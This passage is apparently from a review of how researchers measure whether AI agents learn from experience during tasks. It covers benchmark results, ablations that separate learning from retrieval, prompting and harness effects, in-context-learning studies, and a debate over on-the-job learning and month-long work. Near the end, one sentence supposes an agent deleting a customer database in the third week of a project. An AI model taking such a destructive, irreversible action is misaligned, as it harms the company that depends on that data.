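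Individual runs show the two kinds of failure more clearly. In one sales run, the agent decided it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed in New York and forecast flat sales. In the next feedback, its score fell from 0.945 to 0.936. It then decided it had underestimated demand for the same bed and raised its 2039 forecast from 228 to 499. In a cohort-studies run, the agent had seen three earlier studies with variables that the fifteenth dataset lacked. It dismissed 28 of the 36 patient groups as belonging to another study and gave them all the same survival estimates.

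### A second day at a simulated workplace

*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) presents Trainee-Bench, a benchmark in which the agent plays an intern who has to audit transactions, attend meetings on time and ask simulated colleagues for missing information. Software generates the stream of tasks from 181 templates and fills in new names, files and numbers each time.

To test learning, Fu and colleagues built 50 scenarios, each with two to six tasks on each of two days. The second day has the same types of task in the same order, but the details differ, so the agent can't reuse its answers. Between the days, the environment reports which steps the agent missed, and the agent writes lessons for itself. Learning should be easier here than in AgentCL, where later tasks build on parts of earlier ones, because the agent repeats the same procedures.

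Nevertheless, scores fell between the first day and the second, from 0.42 to 0.36 for GPT-4o and from 0.36 to 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o's score dropped from 0.61 to 0.50 on easy tasks but rose from 0.20 to 0.24 on hard ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that the agent made few mistakes on easy tasks, so it had few lessons to write down, and that these lessons misled it when it failed at a different step the next day.

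That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because no fresh copy did the second day's tasks. The new details may have been harder. DeepSeek-R1's figures are also hard to reconcile, since its overall score on the second day (0.33) is higher than its scores on both the easy tasks (0.28) and the hard ones (0.24). Both models are now old.

A separate experiment suggests that good lessons could have helped a lot. On a set of hard tasks, hints from people raised GPT-4o's score from 0.24 to 0.83. The hints contained the main strategic insights, so the result is closer to an upper limit on what useful notes might achieve than to a fair comparison with the agent's own notes.

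### Streams with known skills and growing harnesses

*LifelongAgentBench*, an earlier benchmark from 2025, builds its streams around explicit skills in three environments: databases, an operating system and a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts). Because the designers know which skills each task requires, they can tell which ones two tasks share. Asawa and colleagues object that current models already have these general skills, such as using standard database commands, before the stream begins, so there is little left to learn.

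Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* (September 2026) changes the harness instead of the tasks. Over 17 streams and 802 tasks, the agent receives more and more tools, written skills or specialist agents it can delegate to. In one of the benchmark's two modes, the agent carries no experience forward, but its scores on tasks from earlier stages can still fall because having more options gives it more ways to choose badly. The worst reported decline was 34.7% after specialist agents were added, compared with 5.3% for tools and 4.0% for skills.

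This matters for measuring forgetting in any changing environment. If an experienced agent drops 20 points on an old task and a fresh copy in the same enlarged harness drops 15, lost or misleading memories account for only about five of those 20 points. The formula for forgetting doesn't include the comparison with a fresh copy, so the experimenter has to add it.

### The effect of task order

Two tasks may not help each other equally. Suppose practice with orders raises an agent's score on refunds by 30 points, but practice with refunds doesn't improve its score on orders. The agent shows a gain of 30 points on its second task if it starts with orders, and no gain if it starts with refunds. An experimenter who tests only one sequence would judge the agent a good or poor learner depending on which task came first.

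A fixed order also makes it hard to separate the effect of experience from the quirks of each problem. If the same question always comes thirtieth, a large gain on it could come from experience with all 29 earlier questions or from one early answer that happens to help. Asawa and colleagues therefore shuffle the instances within each variant between runs, except where a domain requires a set order. They keep the variants in sequence, so the results still depend on which variant comes first.

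*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) orders 100 subtasks in each of five domains by difficulty and by how much later subtasks can reuse skills from earlier ones. Agents generally did better when they worked through the subtasks in sequence than when they did each one independently, but the improvement varied widely between models and domains. Real work rarely arrives in order of difficulty, so it would be useful to repeat the test with shuffled subtasks to see how much the agents depend on the order.

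The way tasks are grouped also affects what an agent has to do to learn from them. In Continual Learning Bench, the agent fixes nine bugs in one repository and then ten in another, so what it learns about a repository usually helps with the next bug. If the bugs alternated between repositories, the agent would get the same amount of experience but would have to keep using what it had learned about both, and avoid applying one repository's conventions to the other.

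## Telling learning from better retrieval and better prompting

An experienced agent can beat a fresh copy for reasons that few people would call learning. Suppose an agent handles refund requests for a shop, and after 50 requests it scores 30 points higher than a fresh copy. It may have worked out that the shop refunds shipping only for damaged goods, and now applies this rule to new cases. But there are at least three other possible explanations for the 30 points.

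The agent may be looking up stored answers. If request 51 is almost identical to request 12, the agent can copy its old reply without understanding why that reply was right.

The accumulated text may also act as a better prompt. Fifty complete replies might lead the model to check the order date and answer every question, which it could already do. This is elicitation, and fifty replies from a different shop would have helped about as much.

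Finally, the harness may cause the improvement. It might test every reply and have the model retry after a failure. A fresh copy in the same harness gets the same help, so the gain excludes the effect of that help, but many published comparisons give the copy a simpler harness. Some harnesses also accumulate changes during a run, as EvoTest does when it rewrites the player's prompt after each game. The whole system then improves, even if the model is only following better instructions.

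Stored answers and better prompts still count as within-task learning under the causal definition, because experience produces them. But they have different implications for the next task. An agent that relies on 50 stored answers will fail at the first request they don't cover, while an agent that improved because of a reminder could have had that reminder on the first day.

### Correct rules that an agent ignores

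An agent can write down a correct rule and then fail to use it, so finding the right rule in its notes isn't enough to show that it has learned. In one run of Haunted Inn, the Learn2Play Bench game about assigning guests to rooms, Claude Opus 5 correctly noted that actors can't stay next to scholars and that guests with lanterns can't have the mirror room. It then gave each guest whatever room was safe at that moment, which left no safe room for the last actor. In the next episode it kept some rooms in reserve and its score rose from 100 to 115, although Li and colleagues caution that the guests had changed too.

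A grader who read only the notes would conclude that the agent had already learned the game in the earlier episode, while one who saw only the scores might conclude that it had learned almost nothing. To find out whether the rule guides the agent's choices, an experimenter has to change the rule in the notes and see whether the choices change. If the choices stay the same, something other than the rule must have caused any gain.

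Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found something similar inside models. They placed unrelated words on a hidden grid and gave models a long sequence in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. The internal activity of four open models came to reflect the grid's layout. The researchers then gave examples of a rule, such as "answer with the word two steps down", and asked about a new word. The models mostly failed, with about 40% accuracy on the smaller grid. Several exceeded 75% on that grid when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so much of the difficulty lay in using the layout they had already encoded.

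### Recognising a task and learning a new one

The better-prompt explanation has a long history in research on in-context learning, a model's ability to perform a task from examples in its prompt. A model that sees ten film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" may learn from them how to judge reviews, or it may have learned this in training and only recognise the task from the examples. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call the first "task learning" and the second "task recognition".

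One way to separate learning a task from recognizing it is to give the examples in the prompt random labels. In a sentiment task, the examples still show that the task is about sentiment, but a model can't learn the right answers from them. Min and colleagues (2022) found that models did nearly as well with random labels as with correct ones, which suggested that in-context learning was mostly recognition. Wies, Levine and Shashua reached a similar conclusion mathematically in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023), for models whose training data is a mixture of hidden tasks.

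Pan and colleagues showed that this holds mainly for small models. Across 16 text classification datasets, accuracy with random labels stayed flat as models grew and as they were given more examples. Pan and colleagues also replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, so that a model had to learn from the examples what each number meant. Accuracy then rose steeply with model size. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with arbitrary labels as with the normal ones.

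However, the model may recognise positive reviews using what it learned in training and then look up which number goes with them. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024) makes this objection, and Pan and colleagues had already conceded that what they called task learning might be an advanced form of recognition.

Flipped labels are a harder test. The examples consistently call good reviews negative and bad ones positive, so a model that relies on recognition gets nearly everything wrong. Recent results depend on the model and the task:

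- *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models can't learn the flip. Their answers matched the flipped labels 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another. This is roughly what guessing would give, so the examples disrupted the old habit without replacing it. (The paper also stresses that no answer ever matched both the true label and the flipped one, but none could.)
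- *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all its models could learn flipped labels on some tasks, including models with only about 1.3 billion parameters.
- *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model learned flipped labels for financial news, but needed many more examples than it did to adopt a persona.
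- *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models at different points in their training on eight flipped datasets. They often switched back and forth between the memorised labels and the new ones. On film reviews, small models consistently kept to the old labels, while large ones often followed the new rule.

The two abilities also seem to depend partly on different components. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identified a separate set of attention heads for each. Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between positions in the text. Removing one set destroyed task recognition, while removing the other mainly lowered accuracy.

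Large models can therefore learn at least simple new rules from context, so some gains from text may come from learning rather than recognition. But a model given flipped labels still reuses an old skill, since it only has to judge the review as usual and reverse the answer. An agent in an unfamiliar environment may first have to discover which features matter.

### What each explanation predicts

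Six tests can help tell the explanations apart. The table gives the predicted result of each test if only one explanation were true. The harness column assumes that the harness helps through extra checks or attempts that the fresh copy didn't get.

| Test | Stored answers | Better prompt | Harness | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the instances but keep the rule | Gain mostly disappears | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain remains |
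| Use a rule that contradicts common knowledge | Gain only on repeated cases | Little gain | Little gain, except from lucky attempts | Gain remains |
| Replace the history with an irrelevant one of equal length | Gain disappears | Much of the gain may remain | Gain remains | Gain disappears |
| Erase the notes and history | Gain disappears | Gain disappears | Gain remains | Gain disappears |
| Give the notes to a fresh copy in a plain harness | Copy gains | Copy gains | Copy doesn't gain | Copy gains |
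| Supply general advice from the start | Gain remains | Gain disappears | Gain remains | Gain remains |

No single test is enough to tell learning from better retrieval and better prompting. Erasing the notes, for example, gives the same result for stored answers, better prompts and learned rules. A real agent may also benefit in several of these ways at once, and it is then useful to measure how much of the gain remains in each test.

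If the experimenter supplies the exact rule in the sixth test instead of general advice, a fresh agent that is told about damaged goods should match the experienced one. The gain then disappears even if the experienced agent did learn the rule, so this version measures the value of discovering the rule, not whether the agent discovered it.

### Changed instances in Learn2Play Bench

Li and colleagues ran the changed-instance test on the ten games that vary between episodes. The agent played different instances over ten episodes, and in the control it played the first instance ten times. The table shows the learning slope, in points per episode, averaged over three runs of each game.

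| Model and harness | Same instance | Changing instances | Share of slope kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 | 86% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | 3.16 | 3.57 | 113% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenCode | 4.50 | 2.76 | 61% |
| Kimi K3, OpenCode | 4.19 | 3.31 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, OpenCode | 4.49 | 2.34 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6-SOL, OpenCode | 3.72 | 1.78 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 | 46% |
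| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 4.30 | 3.77 | 88% |
| GPT-5.6-SOL, Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 | 108% |

Sonnet 5 improved fastest when the instance stayed the same, but its slope fell from 4.90 to 2.23 when the instances changed. Opus 5's slope fell only from 4.10 to 3.51. A test with repeated instances would have ranked Sonnet 5 as the better learner. But every model kept nearly half or more of its slope, so stored answers can't explain most of the improvement.

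Records from the game SynergyCorp illustrate the difference. In the tenth episode, three agents faced the same new bosses with a limit of 30 actions. Opus 5 had learned which items on a boss's desk indicate which favours the boss likes, so it often chose well immediately and scored 137, equal to the game's reference score. Gemini 3.5 Flash used one action to test each boss and scored 84. Sonnet 5 worked out each boss's preferences from scratch and scored 67.

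In Poisoner, the game about a king's tastes, GPT-5 Mini stored the wrong rule. In three of its five episodes, it served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets. Its notes recommended always choosing the same position, although the menu changed and the king had rejected some of those dishes. Opus 5 inferred a condition with five features and repeatedly got full marks on new menus.

Li and colleagues don't give error bars for the changed-instance test. In their main results on these games, each Claude model's slope had a standard deviation of about 1.1 between runs. If the noise is similar here, each drop in slope has a standard error of about 0.9, so Sonnet 5's drop of 2.67 is very probably real, but Opus 5's drop of 0.59 could be noise. The two drops differ by less than two standard errors, so the contrast between the models is suggestive but not certain. Two of the ten games also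 have triple weight, so they make up 43% of the result.

Harder instances probably don't explain the slower learning on changing instances, at least for Opus 5. Without memory, its slope was about the same on the repeated instance (−0.49) as on changing ones (−0.41). With the full record of earlier episodes, the slopes were 3.76 and 2.88. After subtracting the memoryless slopes, Opus 5's improvement on changing instances was 77% of its improvement on the repeated one.

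The slopes above 100% don't mean that change helps learning. Because learning slope doesn't reward fast learning, an agent that memorises a repeated instance after one episode can have a lower slope than one that improves gradually over changing instances. Codex may have lost nothing from changing instances partly because it had little left to learn after its first few attempts at the repeated one. A better measure would be the agent's late scores minus those of a memoryless copy, in both conditions.

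The test also can't rule out better prompting, because a reminder to test one thing at a time would help on new instances too. But such a reminder wouldn't include the information that stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion. Improvement on the counterintuitive games is therefore stronger evidence that agents learned something new.

### Irrelevant and corrupted experience

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether agents use the content of their experience. They gave agents in four systems altered versions of their stored experience. They emptied the full records of earlier tasks, shuffled the steps or substituted records of unrelated tasks. They also emptied the short written lessons, corrupted them, replaced them with irrelevant advice or filled the space with meaningless symbols.

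Damaging the full records clearly lowered performance on most tasks, but damaging the written lessons usually made little difference. ReasoningBank, for example, keeps only written lessons. Removing them lowered the success rate on four groups of web tasks, so an ordinary no-experience control would have shown a gain. Yet irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols worked about as well as the real lessons. The result was similar with Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro. The better-prompt explanation predicts this, though it is strange that meaningless symbols should help.

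The lessons may have affected the agents even if the success rate didn't change. If lessons help an agent complete ten more tasks but make it fail ten others, the average stays the same. Zhao and colleagues found tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. With the open model Qwen3-32B, the most common reason was that the lessons distracted the agent from its goal. Comparing the results of each task, or the agent's actions, with and without lessons would show whether the agent ignored the lessons or the lessons had mixed effects.

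The kind of task also matters. Experience of either kind made little difference on questions that models could largely answer from what they already knew. On 100 such questions, an agent with the open model answered 62 correctly with intact records and 65 with empty ones, a difference well within chance. But in Learn2Play Bench, ReasoningBank clearly helped Opus 5 improve. Agents probably rely more on written lessons when nothing in their training can replace them. Li and colleagues didn't try corrupted lessons, so this hasn't been tested directly.

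### Erased notes and notes given to other agents

Erasing an agent's stored experience often has a large effect. According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), the Minecraft agent Voyager reached milestones 15.3 times more slowly without its library of saved skills. The survey also cites MemoryArena, a set of multi-session tasks, where completion fell from over 80% to about 45% when a long-context system replaced one with active memory. The survey presents both results as comparisons of agents with and without memory, but the long-context system could still see earlier text. The MemoryArena result therefore compares ways of storing experience and doesn't show whether experience helps.

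Giving notes to another model can show whether the problem lies in the notes or in the agent that reads them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.4 wrote lessons from successful runs of simulated household tasks. A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, then kept updating the lessons from the same runs. Three other models did worse and worse with the updated notes. Since all three declined, the rewriting must have damaged the notes.

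The same study gave GPT-5.4 correct solutions to visual puzzles and had it repeatedly rewrite its lessons from them. On 19 puzzles it had solved without notes, its accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round. When it wrote the lessons in one pass, accuracy stayed at 100%. Regression to the mean exaggerates the decline, because the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved. Comparing two rounds with notes avoids this problem. On a larger set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy fell from 55.1% after the first round to 38.5% after the tenth, a difference far too large to be chance over ten repetitions.

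Newer agents that managed their own notes improved at first and then declined. The table shows their accuracy on the puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Some decline from the best of many measurements is inevitable. But GPT-5.5 ended ten points below its level without memory, while Sonnet 5 kept a gain of eight points. The same run could therefore show learning, no effect or harm, depending on when it is compared with a no-experience control.

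### Correct experience that doesn't help

Supplying correct experience from the start, as with Epoch AI's strategy guide, tests whether an agent can use lessons it didn't have to discover. *REM* (2026) gave coding agents the correct past experience for each problem, chosen with perfect knowledge of what was relevant. When the agents simply received it as text, they solved no more problems than before. The same memory helped agents of middling ability and made the strongest ones worse. An agent may already know what the memory contains, or the memory may arrive before the agent needs it.

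Lepori and colleagues got a much more positive result when they supplied the missing structure. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 models did fairly well at inferring rules from words arranged in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, the two Gemini models they tested were almost perfect. So these models could apply the rule but lacked a usable representation of the grid. If an agent failed this way, a gain from supplied notes would show that it can use the knowledge, but not that it could have acquired it from experience.

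### Gains that disappear at equal cost

A harness that stores experience usually calls the model more often, and the extra calls alone can improve scores. "Library learning" systems, which save pieces of code or mathematics for later use, illustrate the problem. One of them, LEGO-Prover, writes computer-checked proofs and saves lemmas, small results that larger proofs can build on. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined LEGO-Prover's published records and found that the system had reused only one of its more than 20,000 saved lemmas verbatim, and only once.

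*Is This LLM Library Learning?* (Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) compared LEGO-Prover and two similar systems with a simple prompting method given the same computing budget. None of the three consistently did better than simple prompting, and some of their advantages reversed. An experimenter who compared scores without matching the budgets would have credited the library for those advantages. The study also looked for softer reuse, where a system adapts an old lemma to a new problem, and found evidence against it.

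An experienced agent that reads its notes uses more tokens than a fresh copy, so requiring both to use the same number per attempt can prevent the experienced agent from using its experience. A fairer comparison gives both agents the same total token budget and lets the fresh copy use its share for extra attempts or longer reasoning. The experimenter should then check the records for signs that the experienced agent used its notes.

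### The dispute over what counts as learning

Researchers who accept all these results can still disagree over whether the agents learned. On the broadest view, an agent that meets the causal definition has learned. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning without training* that models learn new patterns during use without changing their weights. De Wynter (2025) agrees in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* that in-context learning fits the mathematical definition of learning, but found in a large set of experiments that it generalises poorly to unseen tasks.

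Others count only a general or compressed lesson as learning. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) uses "experience" only for general lessons extracted from many records, partly because agents that copy old successes make mistakes when the situation changes slightly. This definition excludes the GPT-5 Mini player that kept choosing the same menu position, which seems right. But compression is a poor test of quality. Zhang and colleagues found that raw records usually did about as well as distilled lessons, and agents with full histories also did well in Continual Learning Bench. If learning required compression, some of the systems that benefit most from experience would count as having learned little.

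Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, set the strictest condition, which is that the improvement must remain when the experimenter withholds the agent's notes. They compare an agent with notes to a person who has written a lesson in a diary and benefits only when they think to consult it, whereas someone who has absorbed the lesson can use it anywhere.

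Their main argument is about combinations. Suppose an agent has to combine pairs of $k$ concepts and has stored the answers for $n$ pairs. It gets those right and has an accuracy of at most $c$ on the rest, which it must infer from the stored examples. To reach an overall accuracy of $a$, where $a$ is greater than $c$, it needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{a-c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

stored pairs. With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If the agent gets 60% of new pairs right and needs 90% overall, it has to store 3,713 of them. A system that updates its weights may need far fewer examples if the combinations follow a simple rule, because it can learn the rule itself.

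The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on $c$. If the agent infers the rule from its notes and gets 90% of new pairs right, it doesn't need to store the other answers. Xu and colleagues accept that their limit doesn't apply in that case. They also acknowledge that they haven't compared the two approaches experimentally on leading models with equal computing power. Opus 5's results on changed instances suggest that strong agents can already extract some rules from text, but nobody has measured $c$ for them on the kind of specialised work Xu and colleagues have in mind.

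Xu and colleagues also answer four objections. A larger context window may let a model infer more, but the model doesn't retain what it inferred once the text is removed. Models can already extract rules from examples, but they lose those rules when the examples are gone. Memories, skills and rules may lie on one scale of compression, but Xu and colleagues say this leaves open whether the agent itself has changed. They do count a system that learns what to retrieve as learning, provided its retrieval policy changes with experience.

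The requirement that a lesson survive without notes has a weakness, because the result partly depends on which store the experimenter removes. Undoing a change to an agent's weights would erase a lesson just as completely. The diary comparison suggests a more useful criterion, which is whether a lesson carries over to situations that don't resemble the one that produced it. Xu and colleagues propose testing this by having agents meet concepts separately over many sessions and then face new combinations of them, with and without their notes. The test would compare agents that keep records, agents that keep written rules, agents that update their weights and agents that do both.

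The gain over a fresh copy and Epoch AI's ablated learning score measure how much experience helps, whichever definition of learning is right. The definition determines whether that help counts as learning. Half of the games in Learn2Play Bench repeat the same instance, so their scores show learning only if memorising solutions counts. Spectrum monitoring in Continual Learning Bench mostly rewards having an accurate list of transmitters, which is useful but hardly a general skill. On the strictest view, agents with frozen weights cannot learn at all, so none of these benchmarks can show that one such agent learns better than another.

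## Whether results from hours and days carry over to weeks

Whichever definition of learning is right, employers and forecasters want to know whether agents can finish work that takes weeks. Almost all experiments have lasted three days or less. A well-known argument is that agents will stall on longer work because they don't learn on the job. Some critics reply that agents can already learn enough through text, and others say that agents hardly need to learn on the job.

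### The argument that agents will stall

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made the argument in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, took it further. He doesn't set it out in steps, but it amounts to four premises:

1. Most jobs depend on knowledge and judgement that a worker can pick up only by doing that particular job.
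2. Developers can't train all of this into a model beforehand, because it differs between employers and changes from day to day.
3. An agent can carry only text from one session to the next, and text loses too much of what the agent learned.
4. Nobody will find a much better way to carry it within the next few years.

Patel concludes that agents will do many separate tasks reasonably well but won't be able to work as employees. This conclusion about jobs extends to multi-week tasks only if those tasks depend on local lessons as much as jobs do.

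Patel bases his claim that local knowledge matters partly on his own show. He spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts and pick clips, and rated them 5 out of 10. His human editors became very good by noticing small things for themselves. He also describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel objects that each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and that building a training pipeline for every such detail of every job would cost more than it saved.

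Patel also points out that developers pay for training environments that teach models to use web browsers and Excel, and takes this as a sign that they don't expect models to learn such skills on the job. This is weak evidence, because training a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it. Patel accepts this argument for common tools, but not for skills specific to one company.

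Patel illustrates the limits of text with a saxophone student who makes one attempt and leaves, after which the next student reads notes on what went wrong and tries to play Charlie Parker. The analogy underrates agents in one respect, because a fresh copy of an agent has all the skills of the copy that wrote the notes, whereas the next student has never played. More convincing is Patel's experience with Claude Code, which often reversed an optimisation they had worked out together because the summary written at compaction left out the reason for it.

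Patel's forecasts also show that he expected AI to manage at least one messy, week-long project about four years before it could learn as well as people do. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent manager could in a week, and even odds that by 2032 it could learn any white-collar job as well as a person.

### Patel's revisions in 2026

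In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Patel imagined an agent that could work alongside someone for a full week by the end of 2027. If the user approved of the week's work, the developer would train what the agent had learned into the underlying model. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026), he still thought that agents that have to rely on notes between sessions can't do whole jobs as well as people.

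His forecast changed much more in November. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027, mainly because he now expects AI to automate AI research. In December 2025, he thought it very implausible that an automated researcher that lacked a child's ability to learn could work out how to build a system that had that ability. AI's rapid progress in mathematics helped change his mind.

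Patel (2026) has revised only the premise that no solution will arrive soon. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he still maintains that the lack of basic learning abilities makes models less productive. For example, he says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor.

### Whether long contexts and notes are enough

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning may be easier than it seems, according to Transformer. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel. In a reply to the June 2025 essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought it very plausible that better continual learning would come from building on in-context learning.

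Patel attributes an ambitious version of this view to people who are optimistic about the developers' current approach. Employees often need six months to become productive, so perhaps an agent could keep six months of work in its context window. He replies that this would take too much memory. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, stores about 320 kilobytes of internal data for each token in its window, so an agent that handled a million tokens a day would need 40 terabytes for 125 working days. Patel accepts that designers already have several ways to reduce the memory needed, and he doubts that the architecture is the fundamental obstacle.

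A model must also be able to use such a long context. Amodei told Patel that performance may degrade if developers train a model on short contexts and then let customers use longer ones. Patel tentatively infers that training on short tasks doesn't fully prepare a model for long ones. If he is right, developers could still train on longer tasks, but that would cost more.

Patel would rather move the lessons into the model's weights. One method he favours is on-policy self-distillation, which trains a model to match, without the session's text, the predictions of a copy that has the text. This can preserve only what the copy learned from the text, so experiments on learning in context would still matter if developers adopted the method.

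There is some evidence that storing lessons in weights works better than storing them in notes. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), an agent reflects on its mistakes, and the system stores each repair in an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The success rate was 10.3 percentage points higher than when the reflections were put in the context window. The result supports Patel's doubts about text, but it also suggests that useful weight updates don't always need data from millions of users, which he says existing products need.

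However, the system chooses an adapter by comparing the new task's description with those of earlier tasks, so it still has to look up the right lesson, much as an agent with notes does. When the adapter was mismatched, the agent did worse than the unmodified model. The tasks were also far shorter than a multi-week project.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* raises the more basic concern that in-context learning probably recombines concepts the model already has, whereas weight updates might form new ones. This difference would matter much more for a research project that needs a new concept than for a video editor who has to remember which jokes the host dislikes.

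### Whether agents will soon learn well enough

Other critics accept that agents need to learn better but expect them to do so soon. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that developers would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Patel's remarks in late November suggest that this hasn't happened, although Douglas's wording is open to interpretation. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied to Patel in 2025 that AI would speed up its own development, and gave even odds of flexible learning by the end of 2028. Patel's view is now close to this.

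The best experimental support comes from EBR-bench, where practice made no visible difference in July 2026 but raised the best model's score by five objectives in October. ByteDance's finding that learning speed doubles every three months would be stronger support, but it mainly reflects general skill rather than learning. Neither result shows how agents would do with ten times as much experience.

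### Whether agents need to learn on the job

The reply that has held up best is that broad prior knowledge can replace much of the learning. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic argued on Patel's podcast that developers could automate white-collar work within five years, even without further breakthroughs, by collecting data on each kind of task. Greenblatt was more sceptical about mass automation, but thought something other than learning was limiting agents on most useful tasks. In June 2025 he noted that agents failed to match a software engineer given three hours, typically because they were confused or bad at acting as agents. He expected developers to make up for inefficient learning with a lot of computation and data, and to automate AI research before AI could learn on the job as efficiently as the best people.

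Since then, the length of tasks the best agents can finish has grown from a couple of hours to about a working week, mostly in software and related fields. Developers achieved this without giving agents the human-like learning that Patel had in mind, which is good evidence for Greenblatt's view.

METR's results are weaker evidence about ordinary jobs, because its tasks are self-contained and leave out most of the local knowledge that Patel's argument is about. The remaining disagreement is largely over how much of a job depends on that knowledge. Researchers could measure this by giving the same assignments to people who have spent six months on a project and to equally skilled newcomers. If the newcomers did nearly as well, an agent without much ability to learn might too.

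### What experiments of a few days can say

Some experiments already cover weeks of human work. EdgeBench tasks took experts up to 320 hours, or eight working weeks, and ten playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers would take an experienced player 20 to 40 hours. But the longest agent runs on EdgeBench lasted 72 hours, and the streams in Continual Learning Bench have 12 to 120 instances.

Elapsed time matters because an agent can't speed up everything in a project. A client may take three days to answer a question, and an agent that changes a shop's prices in March may not know the effect on sales until April. It would see only three such results in three months, however fast it works. It would also have to remember why it had changed the prices. Simulated workdays, as in *SCLATE*, can test this kind of memory, but they deliver in minutes the feedback that an agent would wait weeks for in a real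 project.

Experience can remain useful over weeks only if its benefit holds up as more accumulates, and the evidence on this is mixed. In the synthetic task streams of *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, several agents that kept their state had a larger advantage on later tasks, but not all did, and the benefit varied a lot between families of tasks. Epoch AI saw little benefit from extending its runs from 10 playthroughs to 18. In the visual-puzzle experiment, GPT-5.5's notes helped slightly at first but were harmful after 400 steps.

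### Extrapolating EdgeBench to a month

The log-sigmoid curve that describes EdgeBench's averages can also give a score for a much longer run. Zhu and colleagues make no such forecast, so the one here is an original calculation from their published figures. The log-sigmoid that passes through Claude Opus 4.8's averages at 2, 6 and 12 hours has a ceiling of 55.4. After 30 days, or 720 hours, it gives 55.3, 4.0 points more than the 51.3 after 12 hours. More than three of those points would come by hour 72.

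The choice of S-shaped curve changes the result only a little. A log-Gompertz curve, which fitted EdgeBench almost as well, gives an increase of 4.6 points. Extending the rise between 6 and 12 hours as a straight line in log time gives 19 points, but such lines fitted the longer runs clearly worse.

The four-point increase was calculated for Opus 4.8 on the EdgeBench tasks, so it doesn't prove that agents stall in general. The curve flattens early because the agent gets half of its eventual score within the first hour. Progress on a larger project could follow the same kind of curve much more slowly. If the midpoint were 200 hours, with a ceiling of 55 and a $\beta$ of 1, the agent would score 3 after 12 hours and 43 after a month, a rise of 40 points. We can't determine the midpoint for a month-long project from the EdgeBench averages.

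The curve may also overstate how well an agent would do at such work. It tracks the best score so far, which can't fall, but an agent that deletes a customer database in the third week can't return the company to its best earlier state. The curve also describes a model from before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A stronger agent's curve could have a higher ceiling and a different midpoint.

### Why a longer time horizon doesn't show learning

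METR's time horizon suggests much faster progress towards month-long work. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as it has recently, a horizon of 40 working hours would reach 170, about a working month, in seven and a half months. This is consistent with the EdgeBench calculation, because the time horizon grows as developers release better agents, while the EdgeBench calculation gives one agent more time.

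Forecasts of the horizon have so far tended to be too low. *Long-running Agents* extrapolated an older trend, in which the horizon doubled every seven months, and predicted day-long tasks by 2028. Agents have already passed that length. *Planned Obsolescence* (2026) made a forecast for the year in mid-January and by early March described it as clearly too conservative.

Even a time horizon of a month would not show whether the agent learned during the task. Two agents could each finish half of all 40-hour tasks, and so have the same 40-hour time horizon, even if only one of them learns. Suppose the agent that never learns is equally likely to make a fatal mistake at any point. Its chance of success then halves with every additional 40 hours of task length, falling to about 6% for a 160-hour task. The agent that learns as it goes makes most of its fatal mistakes early, so it might still have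 a 25% chance of finishing the 160-hour task.

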